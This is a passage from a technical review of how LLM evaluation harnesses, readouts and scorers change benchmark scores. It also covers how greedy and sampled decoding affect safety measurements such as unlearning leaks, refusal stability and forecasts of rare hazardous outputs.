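The three packages also drew different questions, because each used the seed in its own sampling code. This explains little of the gap on TruthfulQA. The lowest and highest scores differ by 21.7 points, and if the draws were random, that difference would have a standard error of about 4 points. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the gap came from the prompt, the chat format or the scoring rule, because each package fixes some of these choices in its task code. The package versions are old (the Inspect release dates from August 2024), so current ones may give different scores.

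### Changing the readout inside one harness

To keep the questions fixed, Li and colleagues also built their own harness. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on the same 295 TruthfulQA questions under 48 configurations, which combined four prompt templates, three numbers of solved examples (0, 3 or 5) and four readouts: greedy text, text sampled at temperature 0.3, text sampled at temperature 0.7, and log-probability scoring of the options.

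Switching from scoring greedy text to scoring log-probabilities, with everything else fixed, changed Qwen's score by up to 46.8 points. Its score ranged from 14.0% to 69.3% across all 48 configurations.

The configuration also affected which model scored higher. For one pair of models on TruthfulQA, 23 configurations ranked one model higher, and most or all of the remaining 25 ranked the other higher. Part of this disagreement came from mixing generated text with log-probabilities. Among the 36 configurations that generated text, the less common order appeared in at most 13 for any pair, and all 12 log-probability configurations ranked the three models identically. Log-probability rankings were less stable on ToxiGen, which tests whether models recognize hateful text. There, 5 of the 12 configurations reversed the order of one pair. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests,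 all six possible rankings of the three models occurred among the 48 configurations.

In these counts, a lead of one question weighs the same as a lead of fifty, so some of the reversals could be noise. Li and colleagues checked this for four of the TruthfulQA configurations by rescoring the models on three random subsets, each with 80% of the questions. The ranking stayed the same each time, apart from one tie.

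All three models are small, and Li and colleagues compressed their weights to four bits to fit consumer hardware. A smaller test gave mixed results on whether larger models are less sensitive to the configuration. Across four configurations, the range of scores on ToxiGen shrank from 22 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 4 for Qwen2.5-32B, but on TruthfulQA it grew from 49 to 63.

### Matching the questions

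An evaluator can check whether two harnesses agree by running one model through both and saving every prompt, output, extracted answer and verdict. A first run with default settings shows whether the harnesses' published scores are comparable. The evaluator can then match the settings one at a time, rerunning after each change, to find where any difference comes from.

The first step is to check that both harnesses used the same questions. Matching ID numbers don't guarantee this, as Batzner and colleagues found when they compared HELM's published records with their own reruns of HELM. They tested three older models with about 7 billion parameters on 14 benchmarks. On Entity-Matching, where the model decides whether two product listings describe the same item, the published and new runs each had 1,000 identically numbered questions, but none of the questions were the same.

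HELM drew the questions at random with a fixed seed and numbered them by position. Between the two runs, an update to pandas, a library for handling tables, changed the order of the rows that HELM drew from, so the same seed picked different products. An evaluator who matched the records by number would have compared verdicts on unrelated questions and found a large disagreement that the model didn't cause.

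Batzner and colleagues discovered this by computing a hash, a short code, from each question's full prompt and correct answer. That works for two runs of one harness, but two harnesses with slightly different templates would have no hashes in common. To compare two such harnesses, the evaluator can standardize the spaces, then hash the original question, its options in alphabetical order and the correct answer. Because the hash includes the correct answer, the evaluator can also find where the harnesses use different answer keys. The evaluator needs to compare the order in which the model saw the options separately, since it can change the model's answer.

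### Matching the prompts

Next, the evaluator saves the exact list of tokens that the model received from each harness and finds the first position where the lists differ. Comparing the prompt templates is less reliable because, after filling them in, the software may add a system message or chat-format markers, or shorten a prompt that is too long.

Li and colleagues found two such faults in their own harness. One version could insert the marker for the start of a text twice for Mistral and Yi, which is easy to miss when reading the prompt. The other fault was much worse: the harness limited prompts to 2,048 tokens and cut longer ones from the end, where the question was. With five solved examples and a long template, the model could therefore receive the examples without the question, and the harness would still return a score. Correcting this and seven other faults changed individual scores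 by up to 51 points.

If the harnesses send requests to a hosted model, the evaluator usually can't see the tokens and has to compare the full text and settings of the requests instead. If the prompts include solved examples, the comparison should cover the order of the examples as well as their content. Hugging Face notes that the three MMLU implementations used the same five examples but may have presented them in different orders, a possibility it didn't investigate.

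### Matching the readout

The evaluator then sets both harnesses to the same readout. For generated text, this includes the sampling settings, the token limit and the stop sequences, which are strings that end the response when they appear. For whole-answer scoring, it includes any length normalization.

Stop sequences can erase an answer completely. Batzner and colleagues compared HELM's published results for Pythia-6.9B on a benchmark of simple logical puzzles with their own rerun. The published responses were all empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and scored somewhat above zero. Both runs used greedy decoding and stopped at a newline, but in the published run the model's responses began with a newline, so the software cut off everything after it. The published run apparently used a hosting company's servers, whereas the rerun used a local copy of the model.

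Once the prompts and readout match, greedy outputs from the same model should be nearly identical, except for numerical noise. If they aren't, the evaluator can look for differences in the model files, number format or serving software. Li and colleagues found a median score difference of 1.7 points between four-bit and 16-bit versions of their models, but one score differed by 20.7 points.

### Swapping the scorers

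Two harnesses can also give different verdicts on the same text. To measure this, the evaluator runs each harness's scorer on the other's stored outputs. Suppose the results are:

| | Scorer from harness A | Scorer from harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from harness A | 71% | 70% |
| Outputs from harness B | 69% | 68% |

The harnesses' own scores, 71% and 68%, differ by 3 points. Changing the scorer accounts for 1 point and changing the outputs for the other 2. The numbers won't always add up this neatly, because a scorer that searches for "ANSWER:" will fail on outputs from a prompt that didn't specify that format, as happened with extraction in the cybersecurity benchmarks. For likelihood scoring, the evaluator can store each candidate's log-probability and length, then apply both harnesses' rules to the same numbers.

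Masters and colleagues rescored public records of model outputs in this way. On GPQA's multiple-choice questions, changing how the software ran the scoring or extracted the answer moved the score by only 1.0 point. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, the scores from four graders spanned 4.2 points. The graders disagreed about 274 of 5,064 answers, or 5.4%, so some disagreements cancelled out in the averages. The largest change was 20.9 points, on a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, where one rule required a gold medal and another only an above-median result.

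The small change on GPQA suggests that scorers usually agree about multiple-choice answers when extraction works. Masters and colleagues attribute LLaMA's 15-point gap to prompt templates and answer extraction, but according to Hugging Face, the Language Model Evaluation Harness scored the likelihoods of the options and had no generated answer to extract. Running another scorer on stored text therefore couldn't have reproduced the gap.

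### What the scoring code does with failures

Masters and colleagues also read the scoring code in 50 widely used repositories for training and evaluating models. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score. Some counted failures as wrong answers, and others removed them from the calculation.

Two OpenAI libraries can score the same answer to a factual question differently. Both can use a judge model to grade answers, and the software sometimes can't parse the judge's reply. When that happens, OpenAI Evals gives the answer the lowest score on the grading scale. The simple-evals code for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, counts the answer as "not attempted", and one of its reported scores excludes all questions in that category.

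Suppose the judge marks 40 of 100 answers correct and 20 incorrect, and its replies about the other 40 are unreadable. The score is 40% if the answers with unreadable replies count as incorrect, and 67% if they are excluded.

Inspect stops by default when a question causes an error, so users notice the problem. Users who turn this off to complete a long run may lose questions without any count of how many failed or why. Comparing the number of questions each harness scored is a quick way to detect such losses.

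### Verdicts on 1,000 questions

With the questions matched, the evaluator can put the verdicts of the two harnesses in a table. In this invented example, both harnesses used greedy decoding on the same 1,000 questions:

| | B: right | B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A: right | 620 | 90 |
| A: wrong | 60 | 230 |

Harness A scores the model at 71% and harness B at 68%. Their verdicts agree on 850 of the 1,000 questions, or 85%. If the harnesses found different answers to 80 of the 230 questions that both marked wrong, they would agree on the answer to only 77% of the questions.

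Some agreement would occur even if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. With unrelated verdicts, both harnesses would mark a question right with probability 0.71 × 0.68 and wrong with probability 0.29 × 0.32, so they would agree on 57.6% of the questions. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the harnesses actually cover:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.850 - 0.576}{1 - 0.576} = 0.65$$

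A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than unrelated verdicts would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. But kappa depends on how hard the benchmark is. Suppose two harnesses each score a strong model at 95% and give the same verdict on 94% of the questions. Unrelated verdicts would agree on 90.5% of them, so kappa is only 0.37, although the harnesses disagree far less often than in the first example. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the four counts used to compute it.

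McNemar's test addresses whether the gap between the scores could be due to chance. It uses only the 150 questions on which the verdicts differ. If neither harness tended to score higher, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour A or B. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √150, or about 12.2. The observed difference is 30:

$$z = \frac{90 - 60}{\sqrt{90 + 60}} = 2.45$$

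A difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points. These calculations treat the questions as a sample from a larger set. For deterministic runs on a fixed benchmark, the gap is 3 points, with no sampling error.

The test can miss a serious disagreement because two harnesses, like two readouts, can have equal scores while being right on different questions. Suppose A alone is right on 75 questions and B alone on another 75. Both harnesses now score 69.5% and *z* is zero, but the agreement rate is still 85% and kappa is still 0.65.

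Reading a few dozen of the 150 questions with different verdicts is usually the fastest way to find the cause. For example, you would soon notice if B marked "the United States" wrong whenever the answer key had "USA".

### A repeat run as the baseline

The evaluator can judge whether 15% is a lot of disagreement by comparing it with the disagreement between two runs of the same harness that differ only in their random draws.

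With greedy decoding, the two runs should give almost the same verdicts, and any differences come from numerical noise. A 15% disagreement between two greedy harnesses would then mean that the harnesses themselves differ.

When answers are sampled, even two runs of the same harness can disagree. If the model answers question *i* correctly with probability *p*ᵢ, exactly one of two independent single-sample runs gets it right with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). On the invented "Mostly known" benchmark, *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.144, so two such runs give different verdicts on 28.8% of the questions. That is nearly twice the disagreement between harnesses A and B in the example.

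Batzner and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain their results on WikiFact, a HELM benchmark that asks models to complete factual statements. HELM samples these answers at a temperature of 1. The published scores and the reruns agreed about 92% of the time for all three models, which could happen if *p*(1 − *p*) averaged about 0.04. However, the published records had one response per question and the reruns had five, so they weren't quite equivalent. A second local run would test the explanation directly.

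Repeat runs also make it possible to estimate how much two harnesses really differ when both sample. Let *d*(AB) be the expected share of questions on which a run of A and a run of B give different verdicts, and let *d*(AA) and *d*(BB) be the same for two runs of one harness. For independent draws,

$$d_{AB} - \frac{d_{AA} + d_{BB}}{2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i^A - p_i^B\right)^2$$

The right side is the average squared difference between the two harnesses' probabilities of a correct response. It is zero only if those probabilities are the same for every question.

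Even a small excess in disagreement between harnesses can mean that their chances of answering a given question correctly differ substantially. Suppose that repeat runs disagree on 28.8% of the questions in each harness and that runs from different harnesses disagree on 30.8%. The excess is 2 points, or 0.02, and its square root is 0.14, so the probability of a correct response to a given question typically differs by about 14 points between the harnesses. On 1,000 questions, a single comparison of two runs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is too large to establish a 2-point excess. Drawing several responses to each question in both harnesses gives a more precise estimate.

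### Comparing the rankings

Two harnesses can give different scores and still rank models in the same order. If one scores every model five points lower than the other, people can use either to choose between models, but a model may pass a fixed threshold, such as 70%, on only one of them.

To check the rankings, the evaluator runs several models through both harnesses and counts the pairs whose order changes. The eight models in Hugging Face's comparison form 28 pairs. Two pairs change order between the Berkeley code and HELM, and both involve Falcon-7B and another model that scored close to guessing. Five pairs change order between the Berkeley code and the 2023 version of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, including the top two models. LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the Berkeley code but trails it by 3.9 with the other harness.

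If two models swap order between harnesses, the reversal is good evidence of a problem only when each model's lead is larger than chance would explain. The evaluator can check this with a paired comparison inside each harness. The test should include some models with similar scores, because a pair separated by 40 points is unlikely to change order in any reasonable harness. The models should also come from different developers. A test with only LLaMA models would have produced the same ranking in all three MMLU implementations and missed the problem.

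### What a report should disclose

Published results seldom include enough information for these checks. Batzner and colleagues collected results for more than 22,000 models from sources in 31 formats. On average across the formats, weighted equally, only 23% of records include the temperature, 23% the token limit and 27% the platform that ran the model. Of all the individual results, 98% have the platform missing or marked as unknown.

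Besides the full prompt, sampling settings and details of the model and hardware that belong in the record of any run, a report that lets others compare its score with one from another harness needs to include:

- the harness and its exact version, the name and version of the task, and any local changes to the code
- the questions, identified by content, and the version of the answer key

- the readout, with the stop sequences for generated text or the length rule for likelihoods
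- the extraction rule, or the judge model and its prompt, and how the software treats replies it can't read
- the numbers of refusals, unparsed or truncated responses, errors and skipped questions, and the denominator of the score
- the output and verdict for every question
- for a claim that two harnesses agree, the four counts of verdicts and the disagreement between repeat runs

The outputs are the most valuable item, because other researchers can rescore them. Hugging Face released each model's inputs and outputs from the first version of its leaderboard. Masters and colleagues propose a standard package for such records, called a "rollout card". The card also lists which parts of the record were used to compute each score and which were left out. If privacy or licensing prevents full publication, it lists what is missing and why.

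The three TruthfulQA results show that settings alone may not be enough to reproduce a score, because some of the choices that matter are in the task code. Even with complete disclosure, an evaluator can try 48 configurations and publish the most flattering one. Li and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest, average and highest scores over a stated set of configurations, and listing what the evaluator didn't vary. They acknowledge that someone could still choose a set that favours one model. Agreeing on the configurations before anyone sees the results, or having someone other than the model's developer choose them, would make that harder.

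## Choosing a decoding scheme for safety measurements

Greedy text may be the wrong readout for a safety measurement even when an audit finds that it scores within a point of the sampled answers. Safety measurements often concern how frequently a model gives an unwanted answer, such as a private fact its developer trained it to forget, a correct answer to a question about dangerous biology, or a falsehood. If the unwanted answer makes up 1% of sampled responses, it barely affects average accuracy and rarely appears in greedy text, but many users will see it.

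### The chance of at least one unwanted answer

Let *q* be the share of sampled responses to a question that contain the unwanted answer. One response avoids it with probability 1 − *q*, and *k* independent responses all avoid it with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

| Share of responses, *q* | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
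|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each sampled response has a *q* = 1% chance of being unwanted, a set of 100 contains at least one unwanted response 63% of the time. If the model's most probable response is harmless, greedy decoding produces none in any row of the table.

The probability of at least one harmful response is the right quantity when a single response can do the damage, such as by revealing someone's home address. Falsehoods do more harm the more users they mislead, so the relevant quantity for them is the expected number of false answers, *q* times *k*. If a million people asked the model in the opening example for the capital of France, about 42,000 would be told Lyon.

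Greedy text can also overstate how often a model repeats falsehoods, as it does on the invented "Popular errors" benchmark.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an evaluator draws *n* independent responses and none contains the unwanted answer. The true share could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

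The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. A hundred clean responses put the share below about 3%, and a thousand put it below 0.3%. Ruling out a share of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean responses.

This bound gives little assurance about long-run use. If the true share of unwanted answers equals the bound, the next *n* responses have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even 200 clean responses to a question are compatible with an 85% chance of at least one unwanted answer in the next 128.

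The bound also applies only to the prompt and sampling settings tested. To catch facts that a model reveals only when a question is worded differently, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses three kinds of question for each fact. In one example, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the number and asks for the shuttle, and an indirect question describes the disaster without naming it. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any of these questions.

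An evaluator could instead draw one response to each of 1,000 questions chosen at random from those users ask. If none of the responses is unwanted, the evaluator can put the average share of unwanted answers over all such questions below 0.3%, but can't limit the share for any particular question. If the model always gave an unwanted answer to one question in 500, this test would miss the problem about 14% of the time.

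Independence matters too. A thousand greedy runs, or a thousand sampled runs with the same seed, are close to a single observation.

Errors by the judge model can bias the result either way. If the judge misses a fifth of the unwanted answers, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. False alarms matter more when the evaluator counts any flagged response as a failure. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses has about a 47% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 128, so someone should read the flagged responses.

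### Facts a model was trained to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular facts from a model while preserving its other abilities. Developers might use it to remove private or copyrighted material. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) introduced the first formal method for evaluating unlearning by sampling, with guarantees that hold at a stated confidence level.

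They tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have lost the knowledge. They then drew 1,024 responses per question, counted those containing the keyword of the correct answer, and computed the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of a leak. This bound extends the zero-event calculation to any number of events. It exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions.

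That result reflects many observed leaks, not a cautious bound on sparse data. At the 99% confidence they used, a question needs about 80 leaks in 1,024 responses for the upper bound on its leak rate to reach 10%, whereas a question with no leaks has a bound of 0.45%. They also sampled with top-p at 0.9, so sampling without truncation might have revealed more leaks.

*SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, accepts the criticism that greedy evaluation may underestimate what a model retains. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses plain sampling as one of its tests of whether forgotten knowledge can be recovered.

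The largest test so far is by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* responses. If each response either leaks or doesn't, this is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ for each question, averaged over the questions. To estimate it, they draw *n* responses, of which *c* leak, and calculate the share of all possible sets of *k* that contain at least one leak:

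$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if one of 200 responses contains a leak, half of all sets of 100 include that response, so the estimate is 50%. The formula is correct on average, but it returns zero whenever *c* is zero, so a result with no leaks still needs the upper bound.

One of their benchmarks, TOFU, contains questions about 200 invented authors. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on all 200 authors and then applied several unlearning methods to make it forget 20 of them, who account for 400 questions. For comparison, they used a model that had never been trained on those 20. They sampled 200 responses per question at temperature 1 with no truncation, and a separate model checked whether each response implied the correct answer.

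| Model | Greedy text | 1 sample | At least one of 8 | At least one of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO+ENT | 25.2% | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Never saw the facts | 8.3% | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

For NPO, a widely used unlearning method, greedy text leaks on 19.0% of the questions and a single sample on 20.6%, which is close enough to make greedy text a good proxy by the standards of an accuracy audit. The averages are close because two large errors nearly cancel, as in the "Mirror image" benchmark. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that 10.7% of samples leaked on the 81% of questions where greedy text was clean, and only 62.4% leaked on the remaining 19%.

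Differences between greedy and sampled answers don't cancel out when one leak is enough to count as a failure. Within 128 samples, 74.5% of the questions leaked. Even if these include every question that leaked under greedy decoding, at least 69% of the questions that didn't leak under greedy decoding must have leaked as well.

Most of those leaks could be guesses. The model that never saw the facts gives the correct answer at least once in 128 responses on 62.2% of the questions. An author has a limited number of plausible genres or home cities, so a model that keeps guessing will eventually name the right one. By the same arithmetic, at least 59% of this model's clean greedy answers were to questions where at least one sample was correct.

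Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. The table supports this for GradDiff, which leaks nearly as often as the model did before unlearning. It gives weaker support for NPO, whose leak rate is 12 points above that of the model that never saw the facts, and none for BLUR-NPO, whose leak rate is below that model's. A leak rate after many samples is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

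The average share also can't replace the shares for individual questions. If every question had NPO's average of 20.6%, 84% of them would leak within eight samples, but the measured figure is 47.6%. Leaks are concentrated on some questions, so repeated samples keep leaking on the same ones. The evaluator has to apply the formula to each question and average the results.

The number of samples can change which method looks better. One method, LoUK, leaks on 4.9% of questions with one sample, less than half BLUR-NPO's rate, but on 60.2% with 128 samples, more than BLUR-NPO. Model rankings in the harness comparisons also depended on the evaluation's configuration.

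Scholten and colleagues' proposed remedy is to train the model to spread its probability over fewer tokens on the questions it should forget, so that samples tend to match the greedy answer. NPO+ENT in the table adds this kind of training to NPO and leaked slightly more than NPO alone. The remedy worked better in their own experiments, which used a different small model and measured text overlap instead of meaning.

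Two other methods leaked much less often. PMC, from *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025), leaked on 14.9% of questions within 128 samples. RULE, from Reisizadeh and colleagues, leaked on 4.1%. RULE repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and trains against any leaks.

Both rates are far below that of the model that never saw the facts, so these models seem to avoid the correct answers rather than merely lack the information. RULE also trains on samples from the same 400 questions used in the evaluation, so its result is strong evidence about those prompts but weaker evidence about other wordings.

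The results from MUSE-News, a benchmark of questions about BBC articles, are harder to interpret because the table of scores has no row for a model that never saw the articles. With 128 samples, the score, which measures the overlap between a response and the correct answer, reached 0.94 for NPO and 0.97 for the model before unlearning. One example shows that guessing can produce correct answers here too. A question asked for a new bus route number and mentioned that the old one was 666. A model trained without the article gave the correct number, 669, in the most revealing of 64 responses.

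Sampling settings matter as much as the number of samples. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with more samples at temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, but it clearly grew at temperature 0.2 with no truncation. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that top-p matters more than temperature. A top-p of 0.2 keeps only the leading token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, so it is nearly equivalent to greedy decoding. An evaluation with this setting could accurately report sampling at temperature 1 even though it tested little beyond the greedy answer.

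Running time is a weak reason to avoid sampling many responses per question from a small model. Generating 200 responses to each of the 400 TOFU questions took ten minutes, and scoring them took another thirty.

### Hazardous knowledge

Evaluators often measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous topics. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on the WMDP biology questions. For the version unlearned with the RMU method, the chance of getting at least one correct answer rose with the number of samples.

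One correct answer in ten samples is weak evidence alone that a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. A model that picks among four letters at random is right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. The average probability of the correct option is a better measure, since guessing gives 25% however many samples the evaluator draws.

Free-text answers are more informative than multiple-choice answers because they are harder to guess. When the model had to answer without seeing the options, a judge still found more leakage from the RMU version as the number of samples grew, but almost none when temperature and top-p were both 0.2. In one case, the model chose a wrong letter but its written response revealed relevant information, which scoring only the letters would have missed.

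The version unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% regardless of the number of samples and wrote gibberish when asked for free text. Its leak rate was zero because the training had damaged its ability to answer, so evaluations should report a low leak rate alongside a score on harmless questions.

WMDP has no equivalent of TOFU's comparison model, because nobody retrained Zephyr without the hazardous biology. This makes it hard to separate what the unlearned model retains from what it can work out or guess.

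### Refusals that change between runs

Whether a user gets a hazardous answer also depends on whether the model refuses, which can vary between responses to the same request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received responses with different labels.

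Larsen also reports that a single greedy run of Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the majority label 98.7% of the time. The two findings seem to conflict, particularly since 32% of the requests changed label for that model under the same judge.

Both can be true because they measure different things. A request counts as changed if even one of its 20 responses gets a different label. If each response had a 5% chance of getting a label other than the usual one, a single response would match the usual label 95% of the time, but 64% of requests would have at least one unusual label among 20 responses. The 64% comes from the formula for rare answers, with *q* = 5% and *k* = 20.

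The 98.7% figure is the agreement between one greedy run and the majority of five greedy runs. It shows that greedy labels are repeatable, but not that they match the labels of sampled responses. At temperature 1, one response matched the majority of five at that temperature 90.3% of the time. The 90.3% figure is somewhat inflated because the tested response is one of the five.

Larsen's advice that one run is enough at temperature zero is therefore sound for a product that decodes greedily. For a product that samples at temperature 1, a greedy run may give very repeatable results that don't measure how the product answers.

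The average share of requests with a changed label falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial compliance is counted as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable: 89% fell below Larsen's stability threshold, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. Much of the variation therefore comes from a category where it is unclear what the model should do.

Some of the variation comes from the judge, which ran at its default temperature. Larsen found that even when all five greedy responses to a request were identical, character for character, the judge gave them different labels for 1 of 643 requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen2.5-7B. An evaluator can measure this noise by having the judge label the same responses twice.

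### The argument against deterministic evaluation

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should stop treating identical output across runs as the goal. A language model defines a distribution over responses, and a single fixed response per prompt hides most of it. The paper claims that deterministic runs systematically underestimate risk, because jailbreaks, toxic text and other policy violations can be too rare to appear in them.

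The evidence from unlearning supports this claim when one bad response is enough to cause harm, but not for averages. On TOFU, greedy text leaked more often than a sample did, both for GradDiff and for the model before unlearning. The results on harmful requests are also mixed. Scholten and colleagues found that sampled responses from three models were more toxic on average than greedy ones, whereas Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature may have been too incoherent to help anyone.

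According to Joshi and colleagues, rare dangerous responses appear only when the evaluation both samples repeatedly and varies the prompt. A comparison that changes the decoding scheme and the prompt together can't show how much of the missed risk is due to greedy decoding. The experiments by Scholten and by Reisizadeh are better tests of greedy decoding's effect because they keep the prompt fixed.

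The argument also requires distinguishing greedy decoding from deterministic software. Joshi and colleagues separate identical output from a stable distribution of outputs, but their objections to "deterministic inference" are mostly objections to taking one response per prompt. Sampling each prompt with several fixed seeds in a deterministic mode avoids that problem.

Fixed outputs have uses that samples serve poorly, and Joshi and colleagues themselves call them extremely valuable for debugging and regression testing. If a developer changes the serving code and a greedy response changes, the developer knows that the code affected the output and can look for the cause. Finding the same fault from frequencies may take thousands of responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an unwanted answer has gone from 1% of responses to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 4,700 responses from each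 version. A saved seed also lets a developer reproduce a rare bad response and check whether a fix removes it. (The fix may only have changed that one response, so the developer still needs fresh samples to estimate the new frequency.)

### Events too rare to sample

Sampling becomes impractical when the unwanted answer is very rare. Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around ten million responses. If the evaluator knows the exact text of the answer, they can instead calculate its probability by whole-answer scoring, using the plain sum of the token log-probabilities.

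*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses this approach to estimate how easily a model reproduces its training data. In one example, greedy decoding departs from the training text because the right token ranks second at one position. That text would count as not memorized under a greedy test, although users who sample could still receive it.

Given the text's probability *p*, the number of responses needed for a chance *c* of seeing it at least once follows from the same formula as before, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows:

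$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

A text with a probability of one in 10,000 has an even chance of appearing within about 6,900 responses. Calculating that probability requires the product's temperature and truncation rule. Greedy decoding cannot measure it because every text then has a probability of either 0 or 1, as *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes software for privacy audits, points out.

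Even a known text's probability isn't enough to forecast what happens when millions of people ask different questions, since the riskiest question may not be in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this problem. If question *i* produces the unwanted behaviour with probability *p*ᵢ, and each of *n* questions gets one response, the chance of at least one occurrence is

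$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A few questions with unusually high probabilities often account for most of this risk. Jones and colleagues estimate how high those probabilities will go by extrapolating from the highest ones in a small test. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that the logarithm of the share of questions above a given high score falls roughly in a straight line as that score increases. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

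The exponent therefore shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. If the riskiest question in 10 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 100 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 in 100,000, for the riskiest question in 1,000, and about 3 in 1,000 for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 100 questions with one response each would almost certainly have found nothing.

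The main experiments covered requests for hazardous chemical and biological information, using Claude models that are now old. In forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the predictions for the riskiest question were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% over all the settings tested. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

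Most of these forecasts estimate the probability of one specific text, so they miss every other wording of the same information, as whole-answer scoring does. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 questions and searching them for a keyword. The forecasts stayed fairly accurate, but this approach loses much of the saving in compute.

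They also assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. They didn't test what happens when the two differ, as they may if people adapt their requests to the model. Their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular product may receive billions of requests. The method is useful for deciding whether a test that found no failures is reassuring, but a forecast that far beyond the data should have wide error bars.

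A text's probability can also mislead because a model may assign a higher probability to the correct final answer even as it solves fewer problems. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) measured both generated answers and log-probabilities after models unlearned a reasoning skill. In one case, the average log-probability per token fell by 0.14 for the worked solutions but rose by 0.98 for the final answers. Models could solve fewer problems despite such a rise because their errors came earlier, in the reasoning.

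Samples and probabilities cannot show that the information is gone from the model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that a model can pass output tests while recoverable traces remain in its internal representations, much as a probe could rank answers that models almost never gave. It recommends comparing those representations with those of a model retrained without the data. Output tests are still the right way to measure what users can see.

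### Matching the readout to the purpose

| Purpose | Readout | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average factual accuracy for users | One sampled response to each of many questions at the product's settings, or a proxy that has passed an audit | The average says little about individual questions |
| Whether users can still get a forgotten fact | Many sampled responses per question, with several wordings of each question | Compare with a model that never saw the fact, because some correct answers are guesses |
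| Whether a model knows hazardous material | Average probability of the correct option, plus sampled free text that a judge grades | Report a score on harmless questions too, and count refusals separately |
| How often users hear a particular falsehood | Share of sampled responses that state it, or the summed probability of its wordings | Greedy text can show it always or never |
| How reliably a model refuses | Several responses per request at the product's temperature | Label some responses twice to measure the judge's noise |
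| An unwanted answer too rare to sample | Probability of the known text, or a forecast from the riskiest questions | Other wordings and new kinds of question can add risk |
| Whether a software change altered the output | Greedy text, or samples with fixed seeds, in a deterministic mode | Identical output doesn't mean that the answers are safe |
| Whether training removed the information | Internal comparison with a model retrained without it | A retrained model is rarely available for large models |
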